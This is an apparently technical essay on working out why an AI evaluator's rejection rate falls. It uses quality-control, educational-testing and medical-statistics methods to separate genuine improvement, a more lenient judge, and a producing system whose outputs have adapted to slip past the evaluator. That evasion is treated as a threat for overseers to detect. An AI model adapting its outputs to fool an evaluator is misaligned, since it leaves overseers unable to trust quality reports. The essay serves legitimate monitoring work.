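Inspectors can be reluctant to reject an item that only just fails. In Deming's example, the recorded diameters of 500 steel rods cluster just inside the permitted limit, with a gap just outside it. He suggests the inspector may have wanted to protect the people who made the rods, or may have distrusted the instrument and feared rejecting a good rod. Official air quality readings had a similar pattern. They were often 146 to 149 but almost never 150, the upper limit, although the measurement was precise only to within 20.

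An overseer can look for the same pattern if the evaluator scores each output and accepts those above a threshold. A cluster of scores just above the threshold suggests that something is pushing borderline outputs over it. The evaluator may favour passing scores, or the producing system may be revising each output only until it passes. General improvement would be more likely to shift the whole distribution than to create a cluster there, so the cluster is some evidence against cause A as the full explanation, but it doesn't distinguish B from C.

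In Deming's best-known example, an inspector audited finished products before shipment. He examined 225 items a day for two months and recorded an average of 8.8% defective. The control limits for that average and sample size are about 3% and 14.5%, but the daily figures varied far less than they would by chance.

Deming and his colleague David Chambers considered two explanations. Either the factory had something like a machine with twelve stations, one of them faulty, which would produce a steady defect rate of 8.3%, or the figures were meaningless. They knew the process well enough to rule out the first. The inspector was protecting the jobs of 300 people, because of a rumour that the manager would close the factory if the defect rate reached 10% on any day.

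If the true rate had been 8.8%, the daily figure would have reached 10% or more by chance on about one day in four, so two months without such a day would have been extremely unlikely. Deming notes that it made no difference whether the manager meant to close the factory, because people acted on what they believed. The problem ended when the manager took another job.

A chart that checks only for points outside the limits would miss rejection rates that stay unnaturally close to the centre line. The Western Electric handbook also includes a test for this pattern, which it calls "stratification". If an AI evaluator checks 400 outputs a week and the true rejection rate is 20%, the weekly rate should fall outside the range from 18% to 22% in about 3 weeks out of 10. Fifteen weeks in a row inside that range would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Such a run could occur if the engineers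 who maintain the evaluator have a target for its rejection rate and adjust the threshold to meet it.

### Reducing inspection after good results

Factories often inspect less after a run of good results. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods by sample, has formal rules for this. A customer takes a sample from each lot, or batch, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. Inspection starts at the normal level. In the standard's 1999 edition, it then changes as follows:

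- **Normal to tightened:** two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail.
- **Tightened to normal:** five consecutive lots pass.
- **Normal to reduced:** a running score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority approves. A lot that passes adds 2 or 3 points, depending on the sampling plan. A lot that fails resets the score to zero, as does a narrow pass under some plans.
- **Reduced to normal:** one lot fails, or production becomes irregular.

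The reduced level of inspection requires at least 10 good lots in a row. For a lot of 501 to 1,200 items, the usual sample then drops from 80 items to 32. The rules make sense if inspection is accurate and past lots are a fair guide to the next one. In that case, a run of accepted lots is evidence of a low defect rate, and if quality later falls, the smaller samples will probably detect it after some delay.

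Suppose a company uses this idea to decide how much human review its AI evaluator needs. It treats every 100 outputs as a lot and counts the lot as good if the evaluator rejects 15 or fewer. After 10 good lots in a row, the human approvers read only 40% of accepted outputs instead of all of them. At a rejection rate of 20%, only 13% of lots are good, so a run of 10 is practically impossible. At 11%, 92% are good, and the company would cut its review to 40% after about 16 lots on average, or four weeks at 400 outputs a week.

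The rule would reduce review at the same speed under A, B and C. The table shows the consequences per 1,000 submitted outputs, assuming human approvers catch 70% of the defects in the outputs they read.

| Defective outputs | Start | A: better outputs | B: more lenient evaluator | C: adapted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the evaluator | 40 | 16 | 110 | 130 |
| Released after full human review | 12 | 5 | 33 | 39 |
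| Released after 40% human review | 29 | 12 | 79 | 94 |

Under A, the company reads 60% less and releases no more defects than it did at the start, while under C it releases nearly eight times as many.

The standard partly guards against this by requiring steady production, which would rule out a switch soon after the operator had changed the evaluator or retrained the producing system. Gradual drift or adaptation could still go unnoticed. The larger mistake is to let the evaluator's own verdicts decide how closely people check its work. If the company instead based the rule on the problems people found in a random sample of accepted outputs, they would find more under B and C, and review would increase again.

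Deming proposed a different rule for a stable process, which is to inspect everything or nothing depending on costs. If checking an item costs k₁ and letting a defect through costs k₂, full inspection is worthwhile when the defect rate exceeds k₁/k₂. For accepted outputs, the defect rate is the escape rate, which can't be determined from the rejection rate. If a missed defect costs 25 times as much as reading an output, the threshold is 4%. The running example starts with an escape rate of 5%, so people should read every accepted output. They could stop under A, where the escape rate falls below 4%, but not under B or C, where it more than doubles.

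Deming aimed to improve processes until full inspection could end. Papadakis applied Deming's criterion to several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection remained necessary indefinitely in some of them.

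## Checking the evaluator against a fixed reference set

A chart of rejection rates reflects changes in both the outputs and the evaluator. To separate them, an overseer can keep a reference set of fixed, labelled outputs and have the current evaluator rescore them at intervals. Because the producing system cannot affect these outputs, the evaluator must have changed if its verdicts on them shift by more than its usual randomness.

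Stored verdicts are enough to detect such a change, and the labels show whether it is an improvement.

The evaluator must judge the reference items separately from current outputs. If the operator puts both into one request, the current outputs may influence the verdicts on the reference items, as they could have in Xie and Alanwar's batches. Everything else should match normal use, including the software that reads the verdicts. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated which of two answers was better. The software recorded any unreadable first verdict as a win for answer A and didn't count these cases, so the researchers could not tell how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate. If an operator's software treats unreadable verdicts as acceptances, a change in the evaluator's formatting could lower the rejection rate. The operator could detect this with the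 reference set only if its items went through the same software.

### Old and new evaluators on old and new outputs

In the full comparison, the old evaluator and the current one each judge outputs from before and after the fall in the rejection rate, which gives four combinations. The table shows their rejection rates in the running example. In the mixed case described earlier, the defect rate drops to 14%, the catch rate to 60% and the false rejection rate to 3%.

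| | A: better outputs | B: more lenient evaluator | C: adapted outputs | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator, old outputs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| New evaluator, old outputs | 20% | **11%** | 20% | 14.4% |
| Old evaluator, new outputs | 11% | **20%** | 11% | 15.5% |
| New evaluator, new outputs | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Cause B shows up when the new evaluator judges the old outputs. Out of 200 old outputs chosen at random, it rejects about 22 instead of 40. If 3% of verdicts also change at random, about 21 outputs go from rejected to accepted and 3 go the other way. An imbalance that large would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 comparisons. Using the same outputs twice makes the test much more sensitive than using different ones. If the overseer instead compared 40 rejections among 200 outputs with 22 among 200 others, a difference that large would occur by chance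 about once in 80 comparisons.

Causes A and C give identical results in all four rows because the evaluator is the same in both. Under cause C, the evaluator still catches 80% of the defective outputs in the reference set, but only 35% of those the producing system makes now. Testing on the reference set can't show this difference because its items predate the adaptation. Such a test would also fail to detect the problem with the out-of-date judges that Singh and colleagues tested, because steady results on old outputs can overstate how well an evaluator handles current ones.

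An overseer could still use the old outputs in the reference set to find where the evaluator is vulnerable, by measuring its catch rates for obvious and subtle defects separately. To learn whether most current defects are subtle, the overseer would need labels on new outputs.

In the mixed case, the evaluator's share of the fall depends on which change is calculated first. Changing the evaluator first lowers the rate by 5.6 points, and then changing the outputs lowers it by another 3.4. In the opposite order, each change accounts for about 4.5 points. Neither order is more correct, so the best options are to report both results or average them, which gives about 5 points for the evaluator and 4 for the outputs.

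Even if no verdicts change, the evaluator could still be judging up to about 7% of defective outputs differently, because a random set of 200 old outputs contains only about 40 defective ones. An unchanged result therefore rules out cause B as the main explanation for a 9-point fall, but not as a small contribution to it.

### Attributing an alarm to the system or the judge

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li automates this check for companies that use an LLM judge to monitor the quality of an AI product. A cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger judge scores a sample. The main monitor raises an alarm when there is evidence that the stronger judge's scores for any quality, in any topic, have fallen by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An alarm could mean that the product has become worse or that the stronger judge has become harsher.

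To distinguish these, Li adds a reference set of items with human ratings, called an anchor set. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a random item from this set. A second e-process tests for changes, in either direction, in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings. Because the human ratings are fixed, the average gap changes only if the judge's scores do.

A simple rule then combines the two alarms, using a waiting period of W items that Li calls the guard window:

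- **None:** neither process raises an alarm.
- **Judge:** the reference set raises an alarm, and the main monitor raises none, or did so no more than W items earlier, or does so later.
- **System:** the main monitor raises an alarm, and the reference set does not do so within the next W items.

When the two alarms come close together, the rule is to attribute them to the judge, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The product may therefore also have changed when the verdict is "judge".

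If only the product has changed, the probability of a wrong "judge" verdict is at most 10% at Li's settings, however long the waiting period. If the judge has changed, a wrong "system" verdict occurs when the reference set raises its alarm too late. Li calls this the attribution race:

P(wrong "system" verdict) = P(time of main alarm + W < time of reference-set alarm).

Li tested the design on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items per condition. The judge changed after item 300. The table shows how many runs the rule attributed to the judge. In the conditions with 120 runs, the product also became worse in half of the runs.

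| Change in the judge | Reference items | Frequency of scoring | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | 200 | 1 per 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New model version | 150 | 1 per 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| New model version | 50 | 1 per 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 50 | 200 | 1 per 5 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300 | 200 | 1 per 5 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
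| Artificial drop of 0.25, W = 50 | 200 | 1 per 5 items | 120 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25, W = 50 | 50 | 1 per 20 items | 22 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

The new version used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a real model change that raised average scores by at most about 0.07. With the largest reference set, the alarm typically came about 500 items after the change. The rule never attributed this change to the product, and when it missed the change, its verdict was "none".

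The stricter prompt instructed the original model to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. This lowered scores more for summaries than for chatbot answers, so the reference set triggered the alarm sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370. A longer waiting period corrected most of the remaining mistakes but delayed the verdict.

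With 50 reference items and one scoring per 20 items, the method noticed the change in the judge but usually blamed the product. It did so in 98 of the 120 runs with chatbot answers and 112 of the 120 with summaries. The judge scored only 45 reference items in the 900 items after the change, compared with 180 in the larger design. In the artificial test, the main monitor raised its alarm about 300 items before there was an alarm on the reference set. This design had both fewer reference items and less frequent scoring, so Li ran another test that kept 200 reference items and raised only the frequency, from one per 20 items to one per 5. The median delay for chatbot answers fell from 830 items to 430, so frequency matters on its own.

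Li also tried what the paper describes as the usual industry practice, which is to run a significance test at the 5% level on a rolling window of recent gaps after every new observation. When nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers and 67% of the streams of summaries, compared with 3% of each for the e-process. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, raised false alarms in 8% of the unchanged streams of chatbot answers, but it detected the new model version in only 8% of runs, so it was of no use for that change.

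### When the judge becomes more lenient

Li's main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge, which raises scores, can't trigger it. Li acknowledges that this partly explains why the rule never attributed the new model version's effect to the product. The stricter prompt was the real test of whether the rule can separate the two causes.

A falling rejection rate is consistent with the evaluator becoming more lenient. A monitor built to detect falling quality would not trigger under any of the three causes in the running example, and only the reference set could show that the evaluator had become more lenient.

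An overseer could instead monitor falls in the rejection rate, but the chart might then signal before the evaluator had scored enough reference items. An e-process of the kind described for control charts usually detects a sudden fall to 11% within about 135 outputs. At one reference item per five outputs, the evaluator would have scored only about 27 reference items by then, which is too few to be informative. The overseer can avoid this problem by having the evaluator score the whole set as soon as the chart signals, before anyone treats the fall as an improvement. For a set of 200, that takes about as much work as judging half a week's outputs.

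### Changes that an average can hide

An evaluator can change in ways that don't show in its average verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same frozen research proposals. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, both on 48 reference proposals and on 220 others. An operator could correct most of such a shift in the average by moving the threshold.

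The newer Gemma was 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average across the 220 proposals, which could be chance. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This change may well be an improvement in an evaluator meant to reject weak work, though adjusting the threshold would not restore the old verdicts.

The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, so someone who read a few of its reviews might not have noticed a problem.

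Zhang and Yang propose an audit that compares the new version of an evaluator with the old one, using about 200 calls. The operator first checks whether the new version still separates good work from bad, and should not deploy it if it doesn't. The second check is whether the two versions' rankings differ by more than each version's own rankings differ between reruns. If they do, the operator should rescore earlier work or keep the old version. The last check is whether only the general level of the scores has moved, in which case the operator should adjust for the shift. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the audit also gave plausible diagnoses for two later pairs of versions. If an evaluator gives only accept or reject verdicts, the overseer can instead calculate its catch rate and false rejection rate on the labelled items.

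### Trend scoring in school assessment

School assessment has an older form of the same check. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks pupils' performance over many years and uses trained people to score written answers. If scores rise, pupils may be writing better answers or the scorers may have become more lenient. NAEP therefore uses trend scoring, in which current scorers rescore a set of answers from an earlier assessment and staff compare the new scores with the original ones.

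NAEP's *t statistics* describes the comparison:

t = average difference between new and old scores / standard error of that difference.

If t falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, the scorers stop until their trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy, such as retraining. When there are many answers, about 15% of comparisons with sound scoring fall outside this range. The range is much stricter than the three-standard-error limits of a control chart, presumably because a short pause does little harm compared with a misleading national trend. For the 200 old outputs in the running example, cause B would give a t of about −3.8.

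The choice of old answers can make an evaluator appear to have drifted when it hasn't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, study this problem for the testing organisation ETS and note that it also applies when one automated scoring engine replaces another. In their simulations, choosing equal numbers of answers with each original score produced far too many false alarms, while matching the original distribution of scores kept false alarms at the expected level.

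The same would happen to an overseer who built a reference set from past rejections. In the earlier example of random changes, about 15 verdicts in 1,000 change in each direction. On a set of only the 200 past rejections, the rejection rate would fall from 100% to 92.5%, although the evaluator had not changed. On a set with equal numbers of past rejections and acceptances, the rate would fall from 50% to about 47%.

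Donoghue and Sgammato compare the new scores with a second set of scores from the original occasion. If 7.5% of rejections became acceptances when the evaluator ran twice on the same day, a later run is evidence of leniency only if more than 7.5% of rejections become acceptances. In their simulations, this comparison kept the average false alarm rate at about 2% or less, no matter how they chose the answers.

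An overseer can also avoid the problem by choosing outputs at random or by their human labels. But a random set may contain too few defects. At a defect rate of 2%, a set of 200 would include only about four. NAEP selects some answers in proportion to how often each score occurs and others in equal numbers per score, partly so that staff have enough answers with rare scores to diagnose mistakes.

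In extreme cases of drift, testers may treat the same question as a separate one in each year, or drop it from the later assessment. The equivalent for an AI evaluator is to start a new series of rejection rates instead of continuing the old one.

### Keeping old evaluators available

To rerun an old evaluator, the operator needs its model, prompt, threshold, settings and the software that reads its verdicts. Zhang and Yang could keep their open-weight models exactly unchanged, but they caution that a dated version from an online provider doesn't guarantee unchanged weights. Providers may also withdraw old versions.

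If the old evaluator is gone, the overseer can still check for drift by running the new evaluator on old outputs and comparing its verdicts with the logged ones. But the overseer can no longer see how the old evaluator would have judged the new outputs. If both the evaluator and the outputs have changed, this makes it harder to tell how much each contributed to the fall in rejections. Before a planned upgrade, an operator can run both versions on the same outputs for a week or two and record the difference.

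At Pinterest, an LLM labels a daily sample of content to estimate how often users see material that breaks the rules. The LLM must first perform well enough on examples labelled by experts, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). If the estimate later moves enough to raise an alert, the team reruns the LLM on the same sample and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting the change as real. This rerun can expose random errors, but finding drift would require running the current model on content from before the alert.

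### Secrecy

The evaluator's maintainers should not tune it on the reference set. If they adjust the prompt until the old verdicts return, the set will show no drift even if the evaluator's verdicts on all other cases have changed. Wahi guards against a similar problem by hiding a frozen set of cases from the models that propose prompt edits. The system gives a warning if the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the frozen ones.

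A new evaluator may also have seen public reference items during training. Zhang and Yang took their proposals from public conference submissions and found that the newer Qwen recognised 29% of them, compared with 12% for the older version. The two versions' scores differed more on recognised proposals, but those were also older and better rated, so recognition may not explain the larger difference.

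The producing system should not have access to the set either. The set contains defective outputs that the evaluator accepts, and training on these could teach the system to produce more of them. Access would not change the verdicts on the frozen items.

### Refreshing the set

A reference set becomes less useful as current work becomes less like it. The newer Mistral failed on research proposals but not on 48 examples of code review, where it became more lenient but could still tell good work from bad. Even within one kind of work, a small reference set can make a change look larger or smaller than it is. The newer Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the reference proposals, but 0.11 stricter on the others. The shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the reference proposals, but 0.73 on the wider pool.

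A change in the evaluator that affects only one topic is especially easy to miss. If security fixes make up 5% of the work, a random set of 200 outputs contains about ten security fixes, and only a few of those will be defective. Li's design has this weakness because it combines all topics in one test. An overseer who is worried about one topic can include more outputs on that topic and report their results separately.

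Replacing the whole set at once breaks the comparison with earlier months and can hide a slow drift. Suppose the catch rate falls by 3 points each quarter, and the overseer replaces the set every quarter, using the current evaluator's verdicts as the new baseline. No comparison will show a fall of more than 3 points, although the total after a year is 12. It is safer to replace part of the set at a time, have the evaluator score the old and new items on the same day, and keep some original items throughout.

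### When the standard changes

Labels can become outdated even if the outputs in the set still resemble current work. Suppose a company decides that missing comments no longer make a code change defective, and that they were the only defect in a quarter of the outputs labeled defective. If the evaluator follows the new rule correctly, its rejection rate on the old outputs falls from 20% to about 16%, which is intended drift. Its catch rate appears to fall from 80% to 61% if the old labels are still used, but it remains 80% under the new ones.

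*Case as Judge* (2026) describes how to maintain labels in a content moderation system that consults a library of past cases. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels went through double-blind review, and the team accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%. When the policy changes, the team searches for cases the change may affect, and moderators update those cases' labels and the reasons for them.

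The evaluator in that system uses the library to make decisions, so the library could not also serve as a secret reference set. But an overseer can relabel a separate set in the same way and keep both the old and new labels to check how much of a change in verdicts is due to the new standard.

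## Holdout labels from accepted and rejected outputs

An overseer can't distinguish cause A from cause C with a fixed reference set, so somebody has to judge the producing system's current outputs. Holdout labels are trusted judgements on a random sample of these outputs. The overseer hides the labels from both the evaluator and the producing system. The sample must include outputs that the evaluator accepted, because A and C differ most on those outputs.

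### Why labels on rejections are not enough

Rejections are easier to label than acceptances because there are fewer of them, somebody is already working on them, and the evaluator has usually given a reason that a person can check. Many organisations therefore have labels for rejections and almost none for acceptances. The engineers who mark Anthropic's findings as incorrect are labelling rejections, and so were the kernel maintainers who disagreed about Sashiko.

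In the running example, an audit would find 58% of rejections correct under cause A and 64% under cause C. An overseer would need about 500 labelled rejections to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. At 400 outputs a week, the evaluator takes more than 11 weeks to reject that many.

Labels on accepted outputs are far more informative. Among 100 accepted outputs, about 2 are defective under A and 15 under C. An overseer who concludes C if six or more are defective, and A otherwise, would be wrong only about 1% of the time whichever is true. Under B about 12 are defective, which is hard to tell from 15, but rerunning the evaluator on old outputs already separates B from C.

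Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. It arises when the result of a test influences who gets the definitive examination. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983, which Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate with an imaging test for cancer:

| Imaging result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
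|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, imaging caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal images and only a tenth of those with normal images. Scaling each group up to all its patients gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal results and 50 among the normal ones, so imaging catches about 57% of cancers. The bias also inflates the false alarm rate, which is 42% among healthy patients who had a biopsy but about 9% after the correction.

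For an AI evaluator, let a be the share of labelled rejections that are defective and e the share of labelled acceptances that are defective. The corrected catch rate is

s = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·e).

Suppose that under cause C the overseer labels all 110 rejections and one in 20 acceptances. Pooling the labels without correcting for these different rates gives a catch rate of 92% and a false rejection rate of 51%, when the true figures are 35% and 5%. If the overseer labeled only rejections, the catch rate would always appear to be 100%, because the evaluator would have caught every known defect.

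Ravikumar (2026) encountered this problem in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* while testing programs that check whether a recommended film, shop or toy exists in a catalogue. Annotators compared each recommendation with a list of possible matches, and in an early round one of the programs under test had supplied the list. Anything the program had failed to find was missing from the list, so the annotators could not find it either. As a result, the program scored 100% for finding real items on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels and made the lists another way.

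The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976–80, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

A related bias arises when people check both groups but use a weaker standard for one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive X-ray examination, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. A weaker standard for negative results makes the test's sensitivity and specificity both look higher than they are. An overseer would make the same mistake by examining rejections line by line but counting acceptances as sound because nobody had complained.

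### How many labels

The table shows roughly how many labelled acceptances an overseer needs to detect a change from a 5% escape rate, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success.

| Current escape rate | Where it occurs | Labelled acceptances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6% | Cause C | 50 |
| 12.4% | Cause B | 75 |
| 8% | A smaller rise | 380 |
| 6.3% | Mixed case | 1,900 |
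| 1.8% | Cause A | 220 |

Detecting a large rise in escaped defects therefore takes few labels, but detecting a small one may require more labels than the overseer can collect. These figures also apply only if the starting rate of 5% is known. If the overseer has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, telling 8% from 5% takes about 830 labels in each period.

If none of n randomly chosen acceptances is defective, the escape rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 labels the limit is 1%, so an evaluator that accepts 10,000 outputs a day could still be accepting up to 100 defective ones. This result also doesn't show that the evaluator works, because if fewer than 1% of submitted outputs are defective, an evaluator that accepts everything would have an escape rate below 1% too.

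An overseer who wants the defect rate can label separate samples of rejections and acceptances and combine them:

d = r·a + (1 − r)·e.

Most labels should go to acceptances, which make up 89% of the outputs. With 200 labels, the best split under cause C is about 30 rejections and 170 acceptances. On average, about 19 of the rejections and 25 of the acceptances would be defective, so the estimated defect rate would be 11% × 19/30 + 89% × 25/170 = 20%, plus or minus about 5 points. The estimated catch rate would be 35%, plus or minus 10 points.

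Under cause A, the estimate of the defect rate becomes more precise, but the estimate of the catch rate becomes less so. Only about 3 of the 170 acceptances would be defective, and the number could easily be 0 or 7 by chance. The estimated catch rate would then be 100% or 64%, although the true figure is 80%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this problem. In their imaging example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsied patients with normal images would raise the corrected catch rate from 57% to 77%, and finding one would raise it to 87%. An overseer whose system has improved can therefore be fairly sure that few defects escape but have little idea how good the evaluator is.

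### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to estimate the evaluator's error rates once and then correct each month's rejection rate with the formula that Rogan and Gladen used for disease counts:

d = (r − f) / (s − f).

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction with disease as the positive result, which carries over directly to defects and rejections. Papers on LLM judges usually count acceptance as the positive result. They write θ for the share of correct outputs (1 − d), p for the acceptance rate (1 − r), q₁ for the share of correct outputs accepted (1 − f) and q₀ for the share of incorrect outputs rejected (s). Their version is

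θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

and substituting the four definitions turns it into the formula above.

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction partly because it remains unbiased if the defect rate changes, provided that s and f don't. This is an advantage under cause A, where the old values of 80% and 5% give the right answer:

d = (11 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 8%.

Under B and C, however, the rejection rate is also 11%, so the same calculation again gives 8%, although 20% of outputs are defective. If an operator applies error rates from last spring, the correction will present every fall in rejections as an improvement. The size of the mistake is

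error in d = [d·(change in s) + (1 − d)·(change in f)] / (old s − old f).

Under C, the catch rate dropped 45 points, so the error is 0.2 × (−45) / 0.75 = −12 points. Under B, the two changes together also come to −12 points.

In epidemiology, Edwards and colleagues require error rates that are "transportable" to the new data. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates pandemic surveillance, relies on the estimator only "under constant test characteristics".

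The correction sometimes gives an impossible answer, which is a sign that something is wrong. If the rejection rate fell to 4%, below the old false rejection rate of 5%, the formula would put the defect rate at −1.3%. That result must be due to chance or a change in the error rates. When Ravikumar applied the correction to four systems that recommended films, three of the results were negative because one of the error rates was based on only three labels. A plausible answer such as 8% can be just as wrong without any such sign.

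Even with valid error rates, the correction can be very imprecise. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the false alarm rate was estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

Lee and colleagues ask whether using the judge is better than just averaging the human labels, which are needed anyway. If a judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, they find that it must be right more than about 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can be more precise than that average. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two chatbot answers. None was good enough there, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an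 easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), uses labels to estimate the evaluator's net error on current outputs. The rejection rate differs from the defect rate for two reasons: the evaluator accepts some defective outputs and rejects some sound ones. Correcting for both gives

d = r + (share of all outputs that are defective and accepted) − (share that are sound and rejected).

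The log supplies the first term, and a random sample of labelled outputs supplies the other two. The table shows the calculation for the running example.

| Share of all outputs | Start | A: better outputs | B: more lenient evaluator | C: adapted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Plus defective and accepted | 4% | 1.6% | 11% | 13% |
| Minus sound and rejected | 4% | 4.6% | 2% | 4% |
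| **Defect rate** | **20%** | **8%** | **20%** | **20%** |

PPI can distinguish cause A from the other two causes because it uses labels from the month being estimated. With labels from the starting month, the two errors would still cancel and the estimate would be 11% in every case. Old labels are therefore even less useful for PPI than for Rogan–Gladen, which can still produce the correct estimate under cause A.

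A refinement called PPI++ starts from the labels and uses the log to adjust them:

d = defect rate in the labelled sample + λ·(rejection rate in the log − rejection rate in the labelled sample).

If the labelled sample happens to contain too many rejections, it probably contains too many defects as well, and the second term corrects for this. The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the evaluator's verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. The optimal estimate is the weighted average of rejections and acceptances given earlier, r·a + (1 − r)·e, which an overseer can calculate in a spreadsheet.

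How much the evaluator's verdicts add depends on how good they are. The table gives the standard error of the estimated defect rate, in percentage points, assuming 200 random labels from the current month and enough verdicts on unlabelled outputs that r is effectively known.

| Method | Start | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
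| PPI | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

At the start, PPI with 200 labels is as precise as 400 labels alone. Under C, the evaluator has become so poor that PPI hardly helps, and Rogan–Gladen is much worse than ignoring the verdicts. This is because Rogan–Gladen divides by s − f, which has shrunk from 75 to 30 points, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies every chance error in the estimates.

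Chen, Lu and colleagues found a similar ranking in real data. They used three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with 10% of the human votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with PPI and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen. Intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts were narrow, but for some pairs of models they never contained the true win rate.

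### Error rates from another system

Rogan–Gladen appeals to operators because they can reuse one set of labels for several producing systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this reuse can go badly wrong. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two larger models judged their reasoning without seeing the final answer. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as an operator might when comparing a new system with an established one.

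In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%, so Gemma led by 4.8 points. The table shows the estimated lead.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

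When the correction used Qwen's error rates for both models, it made a wrong conclusion much worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. This happened mainly because Mistral Large wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval with Mistral Large as the judge then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead.

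The two systems could equally be last quarter's and this quarter's versions of one producing system. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before sharing error rates, and not sharing them if the values clearly differ. In biology, this check would have shown a clear difference. In mathematics, the differences could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the models were practically level. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing error rates saves much less labeling.

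Fiedler proves that PPI++ does not avoid the problem, because it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula when an analyst reuses one system's labels for another and chooses λ to remove the bias.

A small fresh sample can at least show whether an old calibration still holds. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose using the old labels to predict the new system's average quality, then testing the prediction against new labels. They tried this on 4,961 prompts with five LLM configurations, treating GPT-5's scores as the truth. The old calibration held for three new configurations but failed for one that they had designed to be unhelpful, which scored 0.31 lower on average than predicted.

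In the running example, the old labels showed that 80% of rejected outputs and 5% of accepted outputs were defective. At a rejection rate of 11%, these figures predict a defect rate of 13%. The true rate is 8% under A and 20% under B and C, so the prediction is too high under A and too low under B and C. About 200 fresh labels would usually be enough to show whether it is too high or too low.

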